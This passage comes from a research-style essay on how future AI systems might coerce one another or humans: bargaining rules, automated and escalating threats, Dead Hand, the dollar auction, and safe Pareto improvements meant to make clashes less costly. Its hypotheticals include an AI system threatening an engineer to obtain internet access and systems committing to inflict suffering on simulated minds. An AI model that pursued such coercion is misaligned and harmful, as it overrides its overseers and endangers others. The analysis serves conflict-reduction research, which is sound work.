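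Diffractor admits that this is incomplete, since a game can have many such disagreement points and it is unclear how to choose among them or extend the rule to larger groups. One commenter pointed out that an agent that chooses whole policies in advance could sincerely commit to an action it would otherwise have no reason to take. The commenter also noted that the rule gives agents an incentive to change their preferences before they bargain. If Alice altered herself to enjoy ruining Bob, she would want to press the button, and the rule would reward her for it.

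Diffractor later proposed another rule, the ROSE value. It averages the outcomes of two imaginary versions of the game. In each, one side moves first and pays the other just enough to win its cooperation, and neither side acts merely to hurt the other. Alice again gets $10,000, so having the button gains her nothing. If pressing it made her a $10 profit, Bob would pay her $10, whereas the coco value would give her about $5,000.

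The ROSE value removes the reward for harm that one side can inflict no matter what the other does. Diffractor found that it doesn't fully remove the reward for making only some of the other side's choices painful, such as every choice except giving in. The remaining reward depends on how much the threatener stands to gain, not on how badly it can hurt the target, so a coercer would have less reason to make its threat as terrible as possible.

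Both rules help only if agents follow them. A target could try to remove the reward on its own by refusing most of the time. If Alice demands $4,750 and would lose $500 by carrying out her threat, she loses money on average unless Bob pays at least 9.5 percent of the time. A policy of paying less often would deter her if she knew about it before committing herself. But if she had already set up her device, it would ruin Bob more than nine times out of ten.

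### Fixed and negotiable demands

Premise 2 depends mainly on whether the coercer wants one particular thing or as much as it can get, and on why the target might refuse.

| Situation | Best threat for the coercer |
|---|---|
| The demand is fixed, and refusals have nothing to do with the threat's size | Just above the minimum |
| The demand is fixed, and most refusals come from doubt | Well above the minimum |
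| The demand is negotiable, and the target trusts the commitment | Large enough to win everything the target can pay |
| The demand is negotiable, and larger threats are harder to believe | Somewhere in between |
| The demand is negotiable, and each side can threaten the other with unlimited harm | Everything each side has |
| The target never pays more for a larger threat | No larger than for a fixed demand |

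Schelling's model fits well when an AI system wants an engineer to give it internet access, because the demand is fixed. Nash's model is a better guide when two civilizations are dividing up stars and can verify each other's commitments, because they can settle on almost any split. Neither model covers a commitment that grows after the target refuses, because in both the coercer sets the size of its threat beforehand.

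Agents that can verify each other's commitments should also be the least likely to misjudge each other, so large threats may be most attractive where they are least often carried out. That is reassuring only if the chance of carrying one out is small enough. If the civilization that committed 2 percent of its star had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to carry out its threat, the expected number of victims would still be 2 × 10²⁰, or 2 billion for every human ever born.

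## Cheap automated execution

In the examples so far, Alice pays a fixed $500 to press her button. The second reply to the skeptics is that automation would lower that price, because software can do the work and costs almost nothing to copy. If the price fell far enough, a coercer would hardly mind paying it, so the waste that premise 1 relies on would no longer matter. How far the price could fall depends on what the $500 pays for.

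### What the $500 pays for

A coercer must use resources to prepare its threat and make the target believe it, even if the target concedes. If the target refuses, carrying out the threat takes labor, supervision, energy and equipment. The coercer could have used that energy and equipment for its own goals. The target or its allies may also retaliate.

| Part of the cost | Effect of automation |
|---|---|
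| Preparing the threat | Often higher, since someone has to build and test the system, though it may be reusable |
| Making it believed | Lower if the target can inspect the system |
| Labor and supervision | Mostly removed |
| Energy and computing hardware | Unchanged, apart from gains in efficiency |
| Forgone use of those resources | Unchanged |
| Retaliation | Unchanged |

Adding up energy, hardware and forgone uses would largely count the same resources more than once. Alice's electricity bill already measures what else she could have bought with the money. A system that owns its power plants gets no bill, but it gives up whatever else it could have run with that electricity.

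Suppose Alice spends $300 of her $500 on operators, $100 on a supervisor and $100 on electricity. If a machine replaces the operators and supervisor, her cost falls to $100 and the threat ratio, the harm done per dollar spent, rises from 20 to 100. But if Bob is certain to retaliate by destroying $2,000 of her money, her total cost falls only from $2,500 to $2,100.

Automation probably wouldn't save a superintelligent coercer any wages, because the coercer is already software. Any system that carried out the threat for it would still use computing power that it could have put to other work. The skeptics' case for premise 1 rests on this lost use of computing power, not wages, so they can accept most claims about automation and still call execution a waste.

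### Copying a mind and running it

Copying the software for a digital mind would take about as few resources as copying any other large file. A stored copy does nothing until it is run, and each copy needs computing time for as long as it runs, so a million running copies need a million times as much as one. A coercer might already own suitable general-purpose computers, but it couldn't use them for anything else while they were running the copies.

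Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four methods of estimating how much computing one mind needs and consulted more than 30 experts. In his summary for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. This is a hundredth of the upper figure Bostrom used.

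One of today's AI chips does about that much on a kilowatt. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity for one such mind would cost about $880. A million would cost $880 million a year and need the output of a large power station. One for every human ever born would need about five times the power humanity now uses.

Carlsmith's estimate is for matching human performance on tasks, which a program might do without feeling anything. Nobody knows how much computation suffering requires. If it requires simulating the brain, the computation needed could far exceed his estimate. The table compares his estimate with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimates for simulations at three levels of detail, as listed in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

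| What the computer does | Operations per second | Power on today's chips | Minds the Sun could power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches human performance at tasks | 10¹⁵ | 1 kilowatt | 4 × 10²³ |
| Simulates a network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1 megawatt | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Simulates the neurons' electrical behavior in detail | 10²² | 10 gigawatts | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Simulates the brain's chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | 10 terawatts | 4 × 10¹³ |

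Running a single mind at the most detailed level would take about half the power humanity uses. Automation would not make that practical for a coercer confined to Earth. A coercer with a star would need a quarter of a percent of the star's output to run one such mind for every human ever born, compared with about one part in 4 trillion on Carlsmith's estimate.

### More harm and more threats

A higher threat ratio lets Alice back the same demand with a smaller share of her wealth, which supports premise 3, but it doesn't reduce the harm to Bob if she carries out the threat. The higher ratio also weakens premise 4, because spending $100 on execution now does $10,000 of harm instead of $2,000.

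Cheaper execution also makes more threats worth making. Suppose Alice meets 100 people like Bob, each with a 20 percent chance of paying her $1,000. If ruining someone costs her $500, each threat loses her $200 on average, so she makes none. If it costs $100, each threat earns her $120, so she threatens them all. About 80 refuse, and she spends about $8,000 ruining them, which destroys about $800,000. The lower cost of carrying out each threat has raised her total spending on execution from nothing to 80 percent of her original wealth. Premise 3 might therefore hold for each threat but fail for all of them together.

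Lower running costs also give a coercer less reason to stop partway. If holding down the gradual button costs Alice $50 a day, another day is worthwhile only if it has at least a 5 percent chance of making Bob pay. At $10 a day, a 1 percent chance is enough. Automation also removes the need for human operators to decide each day to go on, since a machine continues unless someone intervenes.

### Taking the decision away from people

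The people who have to carry out a threat may balk. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) includes a general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens. When Leonid Brezhnev had to push a button, he "trembled" and asked his defense minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

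Removing such reluctance makes a threat more credible, even if it saves no money. A machine that acts without a further decision from Alice gives her no chance to back down, so a smaller threat is enough to win the same $1,000. But if the target refused, the machine would almost always carry out the threat, whereas Alice might have relented.

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn took this idea to its extreme in 1960, in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a device that would cost perhaps $10 billion and could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. In a more ambitious version, the United States would publish a list of everything the Soviets must not do, and the computer would set off the device if it detected a violation.

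Ten billion dollars was about 2 percent of what the American economy produced that year, but using the machine would have destroyed everything its owner had, including its own population. A threat that is cheap to prepare and needs no labor can still ruin the coercer who carries it out.

Kahn meant the machine as a warning. According to the Hudson Institute, the think tank he co-founded, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. He thought the machine was not controllable because, if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people "too automatically". He also expected the Soviets to rush to build their own. The two machines' rules would almost certainly conflict, since each set would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a machine. He thought most leaders would sooner accept near-surrender, or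 a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one.

### How automatic Perimeter was

The usual real-world comparison is Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. Its purpose was to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Sources disagree about how much of it was automatic.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), by the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, describes the system as more automated than other accounts do. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff would switch the system on by sending part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If it then detected nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communication with the general staff, it would send a launch order to special rockets, which would fly over the missile fields and transmit the signal to fire. Many missiles could launch on that signal without any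 action by their crews. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated.

Thompson (2009), a journalist who interviewed Valery Yarynich, one of the system's developers, described a larger human role. In his account, the system checked for signs of a nuclear explosion and for a working link to the leadership. If it found signs of an explosion but no link, it gave launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, who then decided whether to launch.

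In a third version, the automatic trigger never went into service. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) summarizes an interview with Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, who said that he and his staff had designed a trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. He said that his superiors had approved it, but that Marshal Akhromeev rejected it on General Korobushin's advice and it "was never realized". Yet Korobushin himself had told Hines about the system a few months earlier.

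Blair and Thompson both describe people as part of the system but seem to disagree about whether those people had a real choice. Leaders probably had to switch Perimeter on, sensors then looked for an attack, and an officer probably made the final decision. Perimeter is therefore poor evidence that a government has ever let a machine make that decision. If Surikov was right, Soviet commanders considered a design that would have done so and rejected it.

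Perimeter also wasn't much of a threat in the ordinary sense, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. According to an article in Slate, a secret doomsday machine is useless for deterrence and can only retaliate. Yarynich told Thompson that Perimeter's designers meant it to restrain Soviet leaders. If they were sure of retaliation, they could wait to see whether a warning was false instead of launching at once. In this case, automation may have made a hasty launch less likely.

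Dead Hand also added costs and dangers. Blair wrote that the Russians were still putting a lot of resources into modernizing it, and he thought the risk of an accidental launch would rise in a crisis. RAND treats a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three main paths to an unintended nuclear conflict.

### Whether automation makes threats more believable

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested how people respond to automated nuclear threats. They asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear launch if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Some participants read that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, and others that a computer would. Those who read that a computer would decide put the chance of a launch about 12 percentage points higher. Twenty percent of them strongly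 opposed NATO using those weapons, compared with 11 percent of the other group.

The results differed for 117 members of the British Parliament, who read both versions without the sentences about who would make the final decision. They put the chance of a launch at about 39 percent for both versions, but were about 9 percentage points less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

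The public also put the risk of an *accidental* launch about 13 points higher when the system was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear could encourage a target to back down, but it should do so only if backing down removes the danger. Suppose Alice's machine has a 50 percent chance of doing $4,000 of harm if Bob refuses, and a 25 percent chance of doing it by mistake even if he pays. Refusing costs him $2,000 on average. Paying the $1,000 she demands also costs him $2,000 on average, because he still faces an average loss of $1,000 from accidents. In the survey, automation raised the public's estimates of both risks by about the same amount, so on this reasoning it should have added little pressure to concede.

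A target that can inspect the coercer's code would know much more than these participants did, including what would trigger the threat and whether anyone could call it off. If the coercer had kept an override, automation alone wouldn't convince the target that the threat would be carried out.

### Execution by systems that gather their own resources

The coercer could release a small system that acquires its own energy and hardware and then carries out the threat, instead of supplying everything itself, as assumed so far. The launch might use almost none of the coercer's own resources, which seems to defeat the skeptics' argument about waste.

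Suppose a coercer owns 1,000 stars. It spends a billionth of one star's resources on a system that settles an unclaimed star and uses all of it to carry out the threat. The launch takes a trillionth of what the coercer owns. But if the coercer could have sent a similar system to claim the star for itself, the threat uses up a star it could have owned, equivalent to 0.1 percent of its holdings. The harm is the same either way, up to 10²⁵ minds by Bostrom's estimate, so counting only the launch makes the threat ratio look a billion times higher than it is.

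In some cases, a coercer really would give up little by carrying out a threat. A coercer whose goals are already nearly satisfied has little use for another star. One that cares mainly about the near future loses little by giving up a star it could reach only after thousands of years, while a target that cares equally about all times would mind greatly what happened there. A coercer that expects to lose its resources anyway also gives up little by using them to carry out the threat. Perimeter was meant for a situation like this, since leaders killed in an attack would have had no other use for their missiles.

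If the system takes resources from others, they have reason to retaliate against whoever released it. The system might also come to compete with the coercer. Either would take resources from the coercer beyond those it spent on the launch.

### Limits a designer could build in

Skeptics can answer that a rational coercer wouldn't release anything so hard to control. The coercer would cap the resources the system could use, specify when it must stop, and keep a way to recall it. These precautions affect the threat in very different ways.

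If the demand is fixed, a cap on harm needn't weaken a threat, as long as the cap allows the minimum harm Alice needs to make Bob pay. If the payment is negotiable, she loses more from a cap. In Nash's model, halving the button's power halves her gain.

Alice would usually benefit if the machine stopped when Bob gave in, because he would then have a reason to give in even after it had started carrying out the threat. But he might refuse at first, to see whether the threat is real. Reliable checks against false alarms would also help Alice, since Bob has more reason to comply if he can trust that the machine won't act against him afterwards.

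A recall that Alice can use whenever she likes damages the threat much more. Once Bob has refused, she would want to use it to save her money, and he knows this. Requiring his consent as well wouldn't help, because he would gladly give it. To keep the threat credible, she needs a recall that works only if he pays or if the refusal was a mistake. Even the exception for mistakes is risky, since she would have a motive to call any refusal a mistake.

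She might hide a recall and hope that Bob doesn't find it. In another experiment, with about 1,060 British adults, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the statement that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. Participants still found the automated threat more credible than the ordinary one, but their willingness to defy the two threats no longer differed by a statistically significant amount. A hidden recall might therefore fool some human targets, but a target that could read the code would find it.

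Distance also makes recall harder. A signal to a system 100 light-years away takes a century to arrive, and by then the system may have finished. A cap set before launch doesn't depend on a later signal, so it is a more dependable precaution for a coercer that uses distant systems.

For a fixed demand, then, skeptics have good reason to expect a cap. But the lowest cap that preserves the threat may still allow enormous harm. In the earlier example, where the coercer demands a tenth of a star-sized civilization's resources, that cap would be about 10²² minds.

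## Commitments that grow over time

A cap on the resources used for a threat protects potential victims only if the coercer sets it before making the threat. The third reply to the skeptics is that a coercer might commit to a rule instead of an amount, such as doing harm until the target gives in, or doing more harm after each refusal. Carrying out the threat could then take a tiny share of the coercer's resources at first and a large share by the end. Premise 3, that the least demanding threat that works takes a small share, might therefore hold for the first day but not for the whole period.

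### Four ways execution can grow

| How execution grows | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm continues until the target concedes | Alice's machine holds down the gradual button until Bob pays | Bob pays, or the money runs out |
| Harm increases on a schedule | The machine destroys twice as much each day | The same, or a cap in the schedule |
| Retaliation meets further retaliation | Bob hits back and Alice responds | One side stops, or the responses get milder |
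| Several coercers outbid one another | Alice and Carol both want Bob's money and keep raising their threats | Bob pays one of them or refuses both |

Harm that continues without growing uses up resources slowly. If Alice's machine took a millionth of her wealth each day, it would need about 2,700 years to use all of it. A coercer with a star might never run out, because it receives new energy every day. If it set aside a millionth of that energy for the threat, the share would never increase. But by Bostrom's estimate, that is enough energy for 10¹⁹ minds, which would suffer for as long as the target held out.

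Whether retaliation dies down depends on how each response compares with the harm that provoked it. If each does 80 percent as much harm as the one before, the total can't exceed five times the first act. If each does 120 percent as much, the total has no limit except the resources of the two sides. Agents who both want to calm things down could still escalate. If each means to return 90 percent of the harm it suffered but overestimates that harm by a third, each response will be 20 percent larger than the last.

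### Doubling from one millionth

A schedule can grow much faster. Suppose a coercer spends a millionth of its resources in the first round and doubles its spending in every later round until the target concedes. After *n* rounds it has spent

2ⁿ − 1

millionths. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, it runs out during the twentieth round. The table compares this with a coercer that adds another millionth to its spending each round and with one that spends the same amount every time.

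| Rounds completed | Spending doubles | Spending rises by a millionth | Spending stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0055% | 0.001% |
| 15 | 3.3% | 0.012% | 0.0015% |
| 19 | 52% | 0.019% | 0.0019% |
| 20 | Everything | 0.021% | 0.002% |

Halfway through the doubling schedule, the coercer has spent only a thousandth of its resources, and it spends nearly half of them in the last round. A schedule that began at a billionth of its resources would last only ten rounds longer, so the initial share matters much less than the growth rate and the cap.

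Doubling the harm each round would keep the coercer's leverage from shrinking as Alice's did with her gradual button. Each round does slightly more harm than all the earlier rounds combined, so a target that has held out so far still has more to lose than it has already lost. This works only for harm with no natural limit, which is one reason it might suit threats to create suffering.

A schedule might also appeal to a coercer that doesn't know how stubborn its target is. If half of the remaining targets gave in before each new round, each round would add a millionth of the coercer's resources to its average spending, for a total of about 20 millionths. Only one target in about 500,000 would hold out until the last round. If 30 percent gave in before each round, average spending would be about 0.2 percent, and one target in 900 would reach the last round. In both cases, the coercer would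 spend little on average, but it would spend everything on any target that reached the last round, as one committed never to concede certainly would.

Without a commitment, a coercer would stop much sooner. If it were demanding a tenth of the resources of a target its own size, it would never start round 18, because that round alone would use 13 percent of what it owned. But the earlier rounds would already have used another 13 percent, more than the 10 percent it could have gained. Two simple models help explain how agents can end up spending more than they could gain.

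### The war of attrition

In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, the biologist John Maynard Smith (1974) asked how long two animals should keep displaying at each other when neither can injure the other. The one that lasts longer gets a prize worth *V*, and both lose time and energy for as long as the contest continues. Economists use the same model, the war of attrition, for strikes and price wars.

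Let *x* be what the contest has cost each side so far. The solution takes four steps:

1. No fixed limit is stable. If everyone gave up at the same *x*, an animal that lasted slightly longer would always win. If that shared limit were above *V* ÷ 2, the animals would also lose on average, and one that gave up at once would do better. They therefore have to vary their limits unpredictably.
2. For an animal to be willing to vary its limit, going on a little longer must be worth exactly what it costs. A small extra cost *c* brings in *V* if the rival gives up in that time, so the chance of that must be *c* ÷ *V*.
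3. A rival that gives up at this constant rate has a probability of *e*^(−*x*/*V*) of lasting beyond *x*. Its average limit is *V*.
4. The contest ends when either animal gives up. The probability that both last beyond *x* is *e*^(−*x*/*V*) × *e*^(−*x*/*V*) = *e*^(−2*x*/*V*), and the average cost to each is *V* ÷ 2.

Both animals spend only up to the lower of their two limits because neither has a reason to go on once its opponent has stopped, as Geritz (2011) points out in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*. On average, their combined spending equals the value of the prize, so neither gains anything on average. Setting *x* equal to *V* gives *e*⁻², a 13.5 percent chance that both will spend more than the prize is worth.

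The table applies this to two equally large AI systems. The model doesn't limit what the contestants can spend, so the figures for the largest prizes are rough.

| Prize, as a share of what each side owns | Average spending by each side | Chance that each spends more than half of what it owns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Practically none |
| 10% | 5% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50% | 25% | 13.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 37% |

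These shares are far larger than the 0.1 percent that a coercer needed in order to demand a tenth of the target's resources at a threat ratio of 100, mainly because Maynard Smith's animals lose equally as the contest goes on, whereas a coercer with a high threat ratio loses much less than its target. If each dollar Alice spends costs Bob $20 and they are fighting over $1,000, then by the same reasoning she loses about $48 on average and he loses about $952. Their combined losses still equal the prize. For the two civilizations, the coercer's average share falls from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

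So the war of attrition doesn't refute premise 3 for a coercer that can do harm efficiently. But it suggests that the target would often suffer real harm, on average nearly as much as it would have lost by conceding. The exact figures are somewhat doubtful, because in this version of the model Alice wins only one contest in 21. Bob gives up just often enough to keep her willing to continue, even though he suffers more than she does.

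The waste is also avoidable. Maynard Smith observes that rational beings would agree to toss a coin, with the loser retreating at once. Animals can settle a contest in a similar way if both recognize a difference between them, such as which one arrived first. In an experiment he describes, a male baboon that had watched another male form a bond with a female left the pair alone. When the experimenter reversed the males' roles with a different female, the other male held back. The difference needn't affect who would win a fight, as long as both animals let it decide the contest.

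### The dollar auction

In 1971, the economist Martin Shubik described an auction that can lead people to spend more than the prize is worth. Two people bid for a dollar, and the higher bidder gets it, but both pay what they bid. Suppose one has bid 5 cents and the other 10. The lower bidder can drop out and lose 5 cents, or bid 15 cents and hope to gain 85. Whoever is behind faces much the same choice after every bid, even once the bids have passed a dollar. Someone who has bid $1.00 and been outbid at $1.05 will lose the whole dollar by dropping out, but only 10 cents by winning with a bid of $1.10. Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues note in *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players* that in experiments the dollar sells for considerably more than a dollar.

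Rational bidders can avoid this if they know how much money each of them has. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, assumed that each has $2.50, that they bid in multiples of 5 cents, and that nobody bids without something to gain by it. The first bidder should then offer 60 cents, and the other should stay silent. Working backward shows why:

1. Nobody can top a bid of $2.50.
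2. A bidder who has already offered $1.55 would gladly add 95 cents to reach $2.50 and win the dollar. A rival who has offered less would have to add at least a dollar, which isn't worth it. So a bid of $1.55 wins.
3. A bidder who has offered 60 cents would gladly add 95 cents to reach $1.55. A rival who hasn't yet bid would have to add the full $1.55. So an opening bid of 60 cents wins.

The first bidder makes 40 cents without any conflict. O'Neill concludes that the auction is "not innately a trap" but exploits irrational bidders.

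His result depends on its assumptions, though. Waniek and colleagues cite later work by Leininger, who found that escalation returns if bidders can randomize, and by Demange, who found the same if bidders are unsure of each other's strength. Such uncertainty seems quite likely among AI systems, since a target might be able to read a coercer's code without knowing how much computing power it controls.

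Spite can also make bidders escalate again. Waniek and colleagues studied pairs of bidders who care at least as much about the other's loss as about their own profit. With O'Neill's budgets, one would pay $2.50 and the other $1.50 in an auction for one dollar. If their budgets were 100 times the prize, the loser would spend 99 percent of its budget. But two mildly spiteful bidders usually stop after one bid. The skeptics' coercer feels no spite, so uncertainty is the more relevant cause of escalation in its case.

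Even the worst dollar auction hurts only the bidders, because the auctioneer keeps the money. The animals in Maynard Smith's model lose only time and energy, so neither model can be used to estimate how much suffering a contest would cause. If two AI systems each spent 5 percent of their resources on a conflict, most of that might go to defenses, weapons and attempts to seize territory. If a tenth of the 5 percent went to carrying out threats against minds that could suffer, the execution share would be 0.5 percent.

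### Several coercers and one target

A threat auction gives coercers a different reason to raise their threats. Suppose Alice and Carol each demand $6,000 from Bob, who can afford to pay only one. If he pays whoever threatens him with more harm, each wants to outbid the other. The temptation is in one respect greater than in Shubik's auction, where the winner also has to pay, because the coercer that Bob pays doesn't have to carry out its threat. A coercer therefore loses nothing by raising its threat unless another coercer tops it. If that happens, the loser has committed to a threat nearly as large as the winner's, and Bob has no money left to stop it.

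Baumann's doubts about such auctions, in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, concern the target's incentives. Suppose four coercers each demand $3,000 from Bob, who can afford to pay only three of them, and each can destroy all his money. The fourth would ruin him even if he paid the other three, so he should pay nobody. Coercers who foresee this have little reason to threaten him. Having many potential coercers also gives Bob more reason to adopt a general policy of never giving in.

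This argument is weaker when the harms add up. If each of the four threatened to make a different group of people suffer, paying three of them would spare three groups, and Bob might think that was worth his money. *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists the effect of having many coercers and targets as an open question.

A third competitor can also help keep a contest going. Ødegaard and Zheng (2022), in *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction*, found equilibria in which the bidder in third place keeps trying to catch up until it falls too far behind. At that point the bidder in second place pauses, which gives the third a better chance of moving straight into the lead.

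### Racing to commit

A careful coercer would presumably cap any schedule it wrote. The race to commit first that Kokotajlo describes in *The Commitment Races problem* suggests why it might not take the time to be careful. Going first here means committing before learning what the other agent has committed to, regardless of clock time. An agent that chooses purely by consequences will give way once it learns of the other's commitment, so it has a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

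Kokotajlo accepts that agents would weigh this against the benefits of thinking longer. But he expects the race to make them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best, perhaps before they are as wise as humans in the relevant ways. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. That could have gone very badly if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

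Kokotajlo doesn't discuss escalation schedules, but they seem easy to get wrong in a hurry. An early system might choose a growth rate because it looked frightening, without working out where it led. It might also define its threat as a share of whatever it owns, and then become vastly richer. If it had ten million of today's chips, 1 percent of its computing power would be enough to run 1,000 minds, by Bostrom's estimate of the brain's computing power. If it later controlled a star, the same 1 percent would be enough for 10²³ minds.

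Hasty commitments are more dangerous when both sides make them. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of something they both want. Verifying the other's commitment takes time, so each may discover the conflict only after its own demand has become final. If both had also attached a doubling schedule to their demands, they would use up everything they owned within 20 rounds, even though the demands exceed what is available by only 20 percent.

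### Foresight and conditional commitments

Skeptics can object that superintelligent agents would see all of this coming. A target that can read the whole schedule should treat it as a single threat equal to the total of its rounds, and either concede before the first round or never concede. Against such a target, adding rounds helps the coercer only until the total reaches the smallest threat that works. For the coercer that demanded a tenth of a civilization and needed 0.1 percent of its resources to back the demand, the first ten rounds of the doubling schedule would be enough. It would have good reason to leave out the last ten, which use up the other 99.9 percent.

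This is a strong reply when one well-informed coercer faces one well-informed target. It is weaker if the coercer doesn't know how much pressure would make the target give in, because later rounds might then get a few more targets to do so. It also doesn't help agents that commit before they know enough to foresee anything, which is the situation that worries Kokotajlo.

Agents could instead make their commitments conditional. Each of DiGiovanni's two systems might demand 60 percent unless the other had already made an incompatible demand. But an agent that promises to back down if their demands conflict invites the other to demand more. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* points out that both might therefore prefer to keep their unconditional demands.

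Both sides can promise to limit a fight without giving up their demands. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study several kinds of promise that others can check by watching what happens. One is disarmament, a commitment not to take certain actions. If both sides could verifiably rule out everything after the tenth round, neither would spend more than about 0.1 percent of its resources, even if they never reached an agreement.

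### Renegotiating after a clash

Agents can also agree in advance on what to do if their commitments conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) models agents that act through programs able to read each other's code. If the programs' default plans would lead to a wasteful clash, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both, and they switch to it if the proposals match.

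In their example, two assistants are scheduling a meeting, and each prefers a different time slot. If both insist, they don't meet and get nothing. A third slot is worth as much to each of them as giving in completely, so agreeing to fall back on it hurts neither of them and doesn't reward stubbornness. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, every agent prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least this far. Each agent then does at least as well as it would under its least favorite of the outcomes that waste nothing.

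If this result carried over to Alice and Bob, it would greatly limit the damage. Among the outcomes that waste nothing, the worst for Bob is to pay the $1,000 and keep $9,000, and the worst for Alice is to get nothing and keep her $10,000. Pressing the button would leave both of them with less than these amounts, so no one would press it even after a clash.

The assumptions are demanding. The agents choose their programs independently, and each can check how the other's program would have responded to different choices. They also have to be confident that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni wants to find out which of these conditions are necessary for the result. He also thinks one of the proposed programs needs reworking because it offers everyone a fallback, which encourages others to exploit it.

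Renegotiation may also remove only the worst part of a conflict. In an example from the research agenda, two agents make incompatible demands, and by default one of them would set off a doomsday device. Renegotiation between their programs rules out the device, but both agents still try to seize control by force.

### Making a clash less costly

The third-slot agreement is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Such agreements can reduce the harm from a conflict without settling who should win it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, consider a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 9 points in a crash. Instead of driving at each other, the drivers commit to act on the result of a harmless copy of the game, in which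 they only announce their moves. If both announce that they will keep going, each loses only 2 points on average. The other outcomes are also at least as good for both drivers as in the original game, and whoever would have won still wins.

The two drivers reduce their average loss to 2 points by drawing lots, so that they crash with a probability of 5 in 12 and both swerve the rest of the time. If the crash stood for two AI systems carrying out their threats, they would still do so in full in about 42 percent of clashes. In another example, only one driver benefits. That driver's loss in a crash falls from 9 to 6 points, while the other's stays at 9.

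Another scheme avoids the crash completely. The drivers agree that, whatever they announce, they will make the moves with the best combined result. If both announce that they will keep going, they pay an outsider the difference between that result and a crash, which is 24 points in the example. They sell the right to this payment in advance and split the proceeds. Each driver still has as much to lose as before if their announcements clash, so neither has a reason to bargain differently.

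If AI systems could use such a scheme, they might lose a large share of their resources in a failed negotiation without harming anyone else. Surrogate goals, like the one Oesterheld and colleagues describe, also remove the harm without changing the execution share. DiGiovanni mentions that the agents could instead simulate a war and accept its result. This would replace most of the destruction with computation, but it would prevent suffering only if the simulation contained no minds that could suffer.

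Agents might fail to use these methods even though everyone would benefit, because several different improvements are often available and the agents have to agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tends to make this choice harder, because payments can shift the gains from one side to the other. DiGiovanni adds that agents might make higher demands if they expect a clash to be mild, which would give their opponents less reason to take part.

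He thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. Early systems, or the people in charge of them, might make crude commitments that rule out such agreements later. A doubling schedule that stopped only when the target gave in would be one such commitment, because the two sides couldn't settle on anything else.

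## Evidence from human conflicts and current AI systems

Nobody has observed a superintelligent system carrying out a threat, but states often carry out threats, and researchers have begun putting language models in charge of simulated states. Economic sanctions are one of the best-recorded human cases. One government, the sender, cuts off trade, aid or finance to make another change its policy, and the sender's own economy usually loses some business.

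### What sanctions cost each side

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) compiles 174 sanctions cases that began between 1914 and 2000. It splits them into 204 observations, because some cases had several targets or phases, and estimates each target's annual loss as a share of its gross national product. The loss was above 2 percent in slightly more than a quarter of the observations and reached 10 percent in only 14.

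The execution share depends on the sender's losses, which the book does not give as percentages. Hufbauer and colleagues found these losses too hard to measure, so they scored them 1 for a net gain, 2 for little effect, 3 for a modest loss and 4 for a major loss. The average was 2, for both successful and failed sanctions. They reason that a sender usually loses a much smaller share of its income than the target does, because its economy is usually much larger. The median sender's economy was 45 times the size of its target's before 1985 and 453 times in the last 15 years of the 20th century. If a target lost 2 percent of its income and a sender 45 times as large lost the same number of dollars, the sender would lose about 0.04 percent of its income.

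| Episode | Target's yearly loss, as a share of GNP | Sender's economy, compared with the target's | Effect on the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain against Germany, First World War | 7.1% | About equal | Major loss |
| Allies against Japan, Second World War | 1.9% | 6 times | Major loss |
| United Nations and United States against Iraq, after the 1991 war | 54% | 169 times | Modest loss |
| India against Nepal, 1989 | 4.6% | 94 times | Little effect |
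| United States and Britain against Malawi, 1992 | 6.6% | About 8,200 times | Net gain |
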